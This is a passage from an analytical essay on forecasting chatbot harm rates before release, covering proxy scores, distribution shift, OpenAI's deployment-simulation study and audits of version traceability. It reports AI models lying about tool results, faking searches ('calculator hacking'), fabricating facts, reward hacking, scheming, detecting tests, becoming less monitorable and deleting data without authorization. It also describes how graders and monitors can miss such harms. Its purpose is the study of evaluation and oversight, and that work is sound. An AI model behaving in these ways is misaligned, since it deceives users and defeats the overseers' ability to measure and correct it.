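An offline score can match human judgment perfectly and still fail to predict live outcomes. Suppose a judge and human graders agree perfectly on which replies are cautious. One change makes replies more cautious by adding long warnings, and users stop reading them. Another does so by asking a follow-up question, and users get better advice. Both changes raise the score by the same amount, but the first harms users and the second helps them. Schultzberg proves more generally that a score can fully explain each change's effect on users even though its movement gives no information about whether the next change will help.

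The evidence has to come from a record of past changes, each with its effect on the score and its effect in a live A/B test, where the developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version. Noise in both measurements makes the relation look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's illustration, the true squared correlation between the two effects is 0.6, which means that effects on the score account for 60% of the variation in live effects. True effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the measurement error adds 1, so 4/5 of the observed variance is real. For live effects, the true variance and the error variance are both 0.09, so half is real. The observed squared correlation is therefore

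0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that saw a correlation of 0.24 might give up on a useful evaluation. It can avoid this by subtracting the known error variances before calculating the correlation. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate was on average 0.37 too low and the corrected one 0.03 too high.

Schultzberg uses the corrected figures to derive a rule: the team ships a change if it has at least a 90% chance of improving the live outcome, drops it if that chance is at most 10%, and otherwise runs a live test. In his illustration, this means shipping changes that raise the offline score by at least 2.94 points and dropping those that lower it by at least 3.02. Even with a true squared correlation of 0.6, about 80% of changes need a live test.

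#### Hidden kinds of change

This record can also be affected by an unmeasured driver, in this case a property of the changes instead of the users. Suppose a company pools two kinds of change, and one kind tends to raise both the score and the live outcome while the other tends to lower both. The pooled record can then show a strong relation even if the score doesn't predict the outcome within either kind. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the squared correlation is zero within each kind and 0.81 in the pool.

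He also simulates a record in which one change in five belongs to an unrecognized type with a weaker link between score and outcome. The method estimates the overall squared correlation at 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33. But 26% of the changes shipped under the rule fail to improve the outcome, although the rule is supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. The same problem arises when a proxy cannot distinguish two groups of users. The team can separate the types it knows about, but it cannot detect the others from the average relation.

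#### A judge that is less accurate on one system

So far the score itself has been noisy but fair. Schultzberg gives an example of what happens when the judge is not equally accurate on the old and new versions. The share of good replies rises from 63% to 65%. The judge wrongly passes 5% of bad replies from either version. It recognizes 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new one's, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. It therefore passes

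0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55% of the old version's replies, and

0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30% of the new version's.

A real improvement of 2 points appears as a decline of 0.25 points, and testing more replies would not correct this. If the team knows only that the judge's error rates differ by at most 3 points between versions, the true change could be anything from −3.8 to +3.2 points. The problem is much less serious if the judge is equally inaccurate on both versions, because every difference then shrinks by the same factor and keeps its sign.

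Models that rate their own work are a concern. When Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4o-mini judge programs it had written, the calibration failed their audit, with an average difference of −0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can label a sample of replies from both versions to measure the judge's accuracy on each, which takes time but needs no live users.

### What a team stops seeing once it ships on scores

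After a team adopts Schultzberg's rule, it runs live tests only on changes with middling scores. It no longer learns how users are affected by the changes it ships without a live test, which are the ones the rule is supposed to make safe. If the relation between score and outcome fails only for large gains in the score, the results of the remaining tests may look the same as before.

This could happen when developers start to optimize for the evaluation. Schultzberg simulates a break after which true gains of more than 2 points on the score no longer improve live outcomes, and larger gains make them slightly worse. The share of shipped changes that fail to improve the outcome rises from about 6% to 31%. Monitoring the remaining live tests detects the break in only 1.7% of simulations. If the team also runs live tests on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise ship on the score alone,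 it detects the break in 96% of simulations, typically after three or four rounds of decisions. The changes must be chosen at random because a team that tests only those it already doubts would still miss failures among the others.

#### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg applies the method to 183 headline changes in real records from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. Each change comes from a separate test. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the live outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

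Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise would have reduced the observed squared correlation only to about 68% of its true value. Even after correction for noise, the squared correlation was 0.023, so the change in rating predicted almost nothing about the change in clicks. Under the rule, a headline could ship untested only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes went to a live test.

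The judge rated headlines for clarity, while readers decided whether to click, and a headline can attract clicks by being unclear. Schultzberg chose this mismatch to show that measuring both the score and the outcome precisely does not make the score predictive, so the result is weak evidence about evaluations designed to match their outcome. He also sorted the changes into ten types, but each type had only 9 to 27 headlines, too few to establish or rule out a relation between score and clicks within any type.

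His outcomes are product metrics, such as clicks or resolved support tickets, not safety harms. This affects both what the method means and how practical it is. To detect a rise in harm from one in 10,000 chats to two in 10,000 with 80% power, a live test needs about 235,000 chats on each version, and the outcome of every chat must be known. Most developers could not build a record of 200 such tests, and each test would expose users to the harm. The method is more realistic for common, mild failures, such as unhelpful refusals.

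### Treating unmeasured shifts as noise

When nobody can list the hidden drivers, evaluators can also treat them as many small random changes, as Jin and colleagues did, and estimate the typical size of their combined effect from past records. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) uses this approach to decide which past data to rely on. In its basic model, the probability p of any event changes between periods by a random amount with mean zero and variance κp(1 − p), where κ is the strength of the shift. With κ = 0.03, a harm rate of 3% would typically change by about 3 percentage points between periods, enough to double it.

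In one prediction problem, the outcome of interest takes two periods to appear, so the only complete records are old. A more recent group has only an early outcome, and the newest group has no outcomes yet. An analyst can predict the long-term outcome from the old records, use the recent group's early outcome in its place, or combine the two by learning from the old records how the early outcome predicts the later one and applying that relation to the recent group. For a chatbot, the early outcome might be a complaint on the same day and the later one an injury within a year.

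In the model, the shift between the old and recent groups adds an error equal to κ times the variance in the long-term outcome that the analyst's variables don't explain. The hybrid method also uses the early outcome, which explains some of that variance, so its error is smaller. The shift from the recent group to the newest one adds the same error to all three methods, so switching between them cannot remove it.

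Bansak and colleagues tested this on the records of 3,033 Tennessee schoolchildren, predicting second-grade test scores. The early outcomes ranged from kindergarten attendance, which was weakly related to those scores, to first-grade results, which were strongly related. They created the shift themselves by randomly reassigning some children's background characteristics to other children. At every strength of shift, the hybrid roughly matched or beat the better of the two alternatives. When the shift was strong enough, none of the methods made useful predictions.

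Their second dataset contained a real shift. They predicted the share of time asylum seekers in the Netherlands would spend in work over their first two years, with employment in the first year as the early outcome. For people who arrived in the summer of 2018, the hybrid's mean squared error was 20 to 25% lower than that of either alternative. This result is more relevant to deployment than the school test, but it covers one group of arrivals and measures the accuracy of individual predictions, not of an overall rate.

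The assumption that shifts average zero is doubtful for a safety test. If a developer always recruits calm volunteers and always releases to the public, the test will be too optimistic every time. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, allow for such a consistent error. They treat the gap between a surrogate estimate and the real rate as a random draw with mean ρ and variance γ², and estimate both from past cases in which someone eventually measured the real rate. The estimate of γ² is the variance of the past gaps minus the part due to sampling error. If the new surrogate estimate is s, with standard error σ, the adjusted 95% interval is

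s − ρ ± 1.96 × √(σ² + γ²).

Suppose the chatbot's developer has five earlier releases, and their test rates minus their live harm rates were 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4 percentage points. The average gap is −2, with a variance of 2. If each test had 1,000 chats and a harm rate near 3%, sampling error contributes about 0.3 to that variance, leaving γ² = 1.7. For the new model's test rate of 3%, the adjusted estimate is 5%, with an interval from 2.2% to 7.8%. The unadjusted interval, from 1.9% to 4.1%, is entirely below the release limit. The adjusted interval contains the true rate of 6%, and the developer could calculate it without any information about distress. But it extends well below the limit, so it cannot settle whether to release the model.

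Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues at Meta tested the adjustment by treating each past case in turn as the new one. The first dataset was online comments from 25 publications, where a text classifier estimated the share of toxic comments and human labels gave the real share. The 95% intervals from the classifier and the human labels overlapped for 64% of publications before the adjustment and 96% after it. In the second dataset, a collection of controlled experiments with long-term outcomes, overlap rose from 68% to 100%. As with the hotel searches, overlap is a lenient standard, and the adjusted intervals were wider than those from measuring the real outcome directly, by a factor of 1.3 in the first dataset and 2.9 in the second.

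There must be enough past cases, and they must resemble the new one. With only a handful, the estimates of ρ and γ² are uncertain, and Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues offer a version of the method that resamples the past cases to allow for this. No version can correct for a change unlike any in the record. Bansak and colleagues give the example of a new technology that disrupts an economy and makes all earlier data useless. Giving a chatbot access to users' bank accounts may be a similar change, even if the developer's earlier forecasts matched production traffic well.

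## Forecasts checked against production traffic

OpenAI has forecast misbehavior rates for several ChatGPT models and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. They take conversations that users recently had with the model about to be replaced, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for various kinds of misbehavior, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks a sample of real conversations with the new model.

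The study, published in June 2026, used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Graders based on GPT-5 Thinking checked the conversations for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven categories cover content, such as hateful or sexual material, and most of the rest cover conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned.

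The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in its comparison figures, both of which had favored the simulation.

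### What replaying a conversation carries over

By replaying whole conversations, an evaluator no longer has to compare test and deployment by summaries such as topic and length. Write D(i) for how common conversation i is in recent traffic, Q(i) for how common it will be after release, and m(i) for the probability that the new model's reply to it is misbehavior. Then

forecast = Σ D(i) m(i), and

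deployment rate = Σ Q(i) m(i).

The forecast and the production result are equal if the mix of conversations stays the same and the simulation runs the model as the live service does. Evaluators don't have to list the causes of distribution shift or calculate weights, because the conversations already contain the effects of every cause that shows in the text.

In the running example, suppose 40% of the current model's users are already in distress. Then 40% of the replayed conversations come from distressed users and include whatever they wrote about their state. If a grader can recognize harm, the forecast is 6%, without a flag or a sleep question. But if only 25% of current users are distressed and the new release will raise that to 40%, the forecast is

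0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 12% = 4.5%,

and the developer releases a system that exceeds its limit.

The simulation does not carry over factors outside the text, such as the reader's circumstances and the state of files and accounts. The new model also responds to conversations in which the earlier replies were written by the old one. Because the simulation stops after a single response, it cannot show how users would adapt to the new model. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

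### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations, which consist of production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across nine content categories and three releases, 13 of the 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts did so for 7.

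Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply to any prompt, so the evaluation predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a forecast of 4%, an error of that size would mean a true rate of either 2.7%, which is below the chatbot's 5% limit, or 6%, which is above it.

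The correlation between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91 across 60 category-release pairs. Some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others, so any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

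Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this "no change" forecast, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by the probability it gave the observed counts. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Developers cannot use this split before release, because they don't yet know which rates will change that much. The split also favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where the rate changed a lot.

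The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

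In the first row, lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. The worst forecast is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast a large fall, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, which is more dangerous for a release decision than being too high.

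The simulation also gave better rate estimates than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they had corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. Challenging Prompts was also a fairly weak baseline, since they converted its scores to production rates using a line fitted to just three earlier models.

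#### Looking for new kinds of misbehavior

The team could forecast rates only for the kinds of misbehavior on its list, so it also ran an automated audit of the simulated replies to find others. This audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehavior.

How reassuring that is depends on the audit's sensitivity. The team assumed that there were at most ten new types and that the audit would find any type that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A type with a true rate of 0.003% would occur about 20 times on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. Under these assumptions, the audit was unlikely to miss any new type above that rate. The only evidence for the audit's sensitivity is the case of calculator hacking,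 which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

### Which hidden driver caused the largest errors

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from GPT-5.2's deployment and one from its own. Call the resulting misbehavior rates a and b, and the actual production rate c. Then

a / c = (a / b) × (b / c).

The left side is the forecast error. The ratio a/b shows the effect of the change in conversations, since the model and the simulation are the same in both. The ratio b/c shows the effect of the simulated environment, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The two effects can partly cancel each other.

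The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed the difference in sampling software that they suspect was the main cause. Better records of users would not have removed the most important causes, because these were in the system around the model.

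This ranking applies to consecutive releases of the same product, a few months apart. Users had little reason to change between releases, and the team warns against assuming that the method would still work if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded. If a release attracted many more distressed users, the error would appear in a/b instead. Misbehavior rates typically varied more within a single deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. The team had sampled conversations from a long period and concluded that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

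#### Simulating the tools as well

Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce. Williams and colleagues tested a possible solution on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4. When the new model, GPT-5.5, called a tool, another model simulated the response, so GPT-5.5 did not act on live systems. The simulating model used the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

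A GPT-5.4 judge then compared one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misaligned behavior were also similar to the real rates.

The second result matters more for a forecast, because a simulation can look realistic and still leave out the rare conditions that lead to misbehavior. The original run provides some of these conditions, including service failures, but it becomes less useful when the new model takes different actions. The sample also included only tasks for which the team had the complete state of the code. A customer's agent working with email and bank accounts could be much harder to simulate.

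### Public conversations as a substitute population

Outside evaluators cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) assembled it by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. Using it to forecast today's misbehavior rates means transporting results from one population to another, because the users were volunteers talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024.

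Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production conversations. Using the forecasts to pick the better of two models was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are surprisingly good for such old conversations, but at that average error, the true rate behind a 5% forecast could be about 2% or 12%.

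Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates on a logarithmic scale, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to production, although no model had shown that behavior when people wrote the original messages. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new failure if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

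The forecasts were worst for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the others. The size of the difference is uncertain, because this figure is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6 they give for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. But it makes sense that the errors were larger, because WildChat contains few long tasks with tools. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled from it had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. If OpenAI published the mix of topics in its traffic, an evaluator could weight WildChat to match, but weighting could not make up for the shortage of these tasks.

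Outsiders also lack access to the model's private reasoning, which the graders for categories of misaligned conduct normally read. Without it, the average error of the WildChat forecasts for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the original study, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the greatest loss of accuracy for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognize from the reply alone.

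They also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers. The resulting ranking almost matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic test conversations, for the 11 models that appear in both. This does not test transport, because the comparison included no production rates for the other developers' models. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both methods could simply be measuring general quality.

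### Evaluation awareness and the lack of overlap

Replaying real conversations also avoids most of the cues that give a test away. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of another GPT-5.2 instance's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 5.38% of production transcripts and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, it labeled 98.9% to 100% as tests, depending on the suite.

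Suppose an evaluator tried to correct a conventional evaluation with importance weights, using the detector's label as the shift driver. The suite of scheming tests, which check whether a model secretly works against its instructions or overseers, had about 10,000 transcripts. The detector labeled 99.99% of them as tests, leaving about one that looked like real use. In production, 94.62% of transcripts looked like real use. The weight for that one transcript would be

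94.62% / 0.01% ≈ 9,500,

while each of the others would get a weight of about 0.05. The effective sample size would be about 1.1. If the model misbehaved in that transcript, the estimated rate would be at least 94.6%, and if it did not, at most 5.4%. The transcript came from a set of questions about literature, so nearly everything the evaluator could conclude about scheming in deployment would depend on how the model handled one literature question. For the reward-hacking tests, which check whether a model cheats to get a better score, the detector labeled every transcript as a test, and no weights exist at all.

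A larger suite of the same kind would help very little. The evaluator would need about a million transcripts to get 100 that look like real use. Changing the tests would be better, either by rewriting prompts as in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* or by starting from real conversations.

#### What the detector measures

The detector shows whether a model can recognize a test when someone asks it to. It does not show what the model believed while it was doing the task. Williams and colleagues also checked how often the model's own reasoning said that it was in an alignment test. This happened in 26.8% of the scheming transcripts and 0.018% of production ones. On that measure, overlap is no problem, since 73.2% of the scheming transcripts contain no such statement and would need a weight of only

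99.98% / 73.2% ≈ 1.4.

The largest weight is therefore either 9,500 or 1.4, depending on the measure, and neither is clearly right. A model may recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning, which would make 1.4 too optimistic. The detector behind the 9,500 figure seems to have relied largely on obvious features of format, and format is a shift driver only if it affects the model's behavior.

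Some evidence suggests that awareness affects behavior. The team used another model to look for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the task is overseen or scored, and to rate its influence on decisions from 0 to 100. The average rating was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in production. These ratings are one model's judgments of another's reasoning, so an experiment that changed only the cues would be more convincing.

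The simulation did not reproduce test awareness perfectly either. Explicit statements about being tested were rare in both settings, but about 2.6 times as common in production as in the simulation. A reply in the comments on Williams and colleagues' forum post suggests that tool errors and unexpected file changes prompt such statements, so a simulation without realistic tools produces fewer of them. If so, whether a model suspects a test depends partly on the state of the tools, which is outside the text of the conversation.

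### When a forecast matches production but misses the harm

Comparing a forecast with later traffic cannot reveal an error that affects both. The study left out users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and access through the programming interface. It applied these filters both before and after release. In the running example, suppose distressed users prefer temporary chats, so that they make up 40% of all users but only 20% of those the developer studies. The forecast is then

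0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 12% = 4%,

and the later check also gives 4%, while the rate across all users is 6%. The forecast looks perfect, and the developer has no sign that anything is wrong.

The graders can cause the same problem. A grader that misses half of all harms will do so both before and after release, so the forecast and the later check will agree. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. But to detect deception, the graders depend on the model's reasoning being readable, and this can change. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a later model, OpenAI reports that monitorability (how well a monitor can infer the model's behavior) has decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol.

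The method also cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. Even if none of 200,000 replies were harmful, a rate of 1.5 per 100,000 would still be plausible, which would mean 15 harmful replies a day for a service that sends a million. Srivastava's bound on black-box testing reflects the same difficulty. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to cause failures, then weighting the results to correct for this. That could help with rare failures in familiar situations, but not with failures that depend on tools or permissions that no earlier conversation included. The study provides no evidence about how often rare catastrophes occur.

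### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish these forecasts. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes the same method for GPT-5.6 Sol, using GPT-5.5 conversations. It forecasts, for example, that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

Both of those figures come from simulations. OpenAI compares a simulated GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulated GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both cancel, just as a difference between two chatbots can carry over when the absolute rates do not. A developer could go further and multiply the old model's actual rate by the simulated change. In the GPT-5.4 study, the simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000, while GPT-5.2's actual rate was 17.8. This gives

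17.8 × 25.1 / 14.3 = 31.2,

which is closer to the actual 39.0 than the original forecast of 25.1. But for non-violent wrongdoing, the same correction turns a good forecast of 12.0 into 8.0, against an actual rate of 11.4. It helps only if the simulation's error is about the same for both models.

The system card also compares GPT-5.5's simulated rates with its production rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. This comparison tests the simulated environment, but not whether users' conversations will change after release. For coding tasks inside OpenAI, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious actions that users had not authorized, such as deleting data. Monitoring of internal use showed an increase of similar size. However, the simulated tools were less convincing than before, and the judge mistook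 them for real tools 42% of the time.

OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts, because it had changed the simulation so much that the new production measurements were no longer comparable. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old measurement software running until it has scored the old forecasts. OpenAI made all of these forecasts and checks, and it also owns the conversations. Outsiders can repeat the method with WildChat, but they need OpenAI's production rates to find out whether it worked.

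### Whether the tested system is the one in use

OpenAI can look up which version of a model produced a reply, but outside evaluators usually have to rely on public documents. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) reviews the public documents of seven model developers and six companies that host models. None of the 13 met the full standard for linking a published safety evaluation to the system in use. The standard requires a version label for the tested system, a label users can see for the system that answers them, and a clear account of which changes lead to new tests or narrow the earlier safety claims.

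The researchers also ran four small probes. Among other things, they found differences between services running DeepSeek V3 and between languages within a single deployment. They could not attribute these differences to a specific cause because no public information linked the deployed system to a specific tested version.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a separate audit of nine developers and seven hosts, reaches the same conclusion. Seven of the nine developers publish quantitative safety results, and all nine offer some kind of version label, but only two publish a central list of which version each general model name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. No developer gives outsiders a way to trace a response to the evaluation of the version that produced it.

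Both audits concern public information, so they show that outsiders cannot rule out that providers are running systems that differ from the tested ones, not that providers are doing so. An evaluator who measured the chatbot's harm rates at 2% and 12% in March may therefore not know whether they still apply in June. A new safety filter or system prompt could change both rates, and even a perfect record of users' distress would not reveal the change. Rerunning the test might reveal it, but six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's audit have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outsiders from trying.
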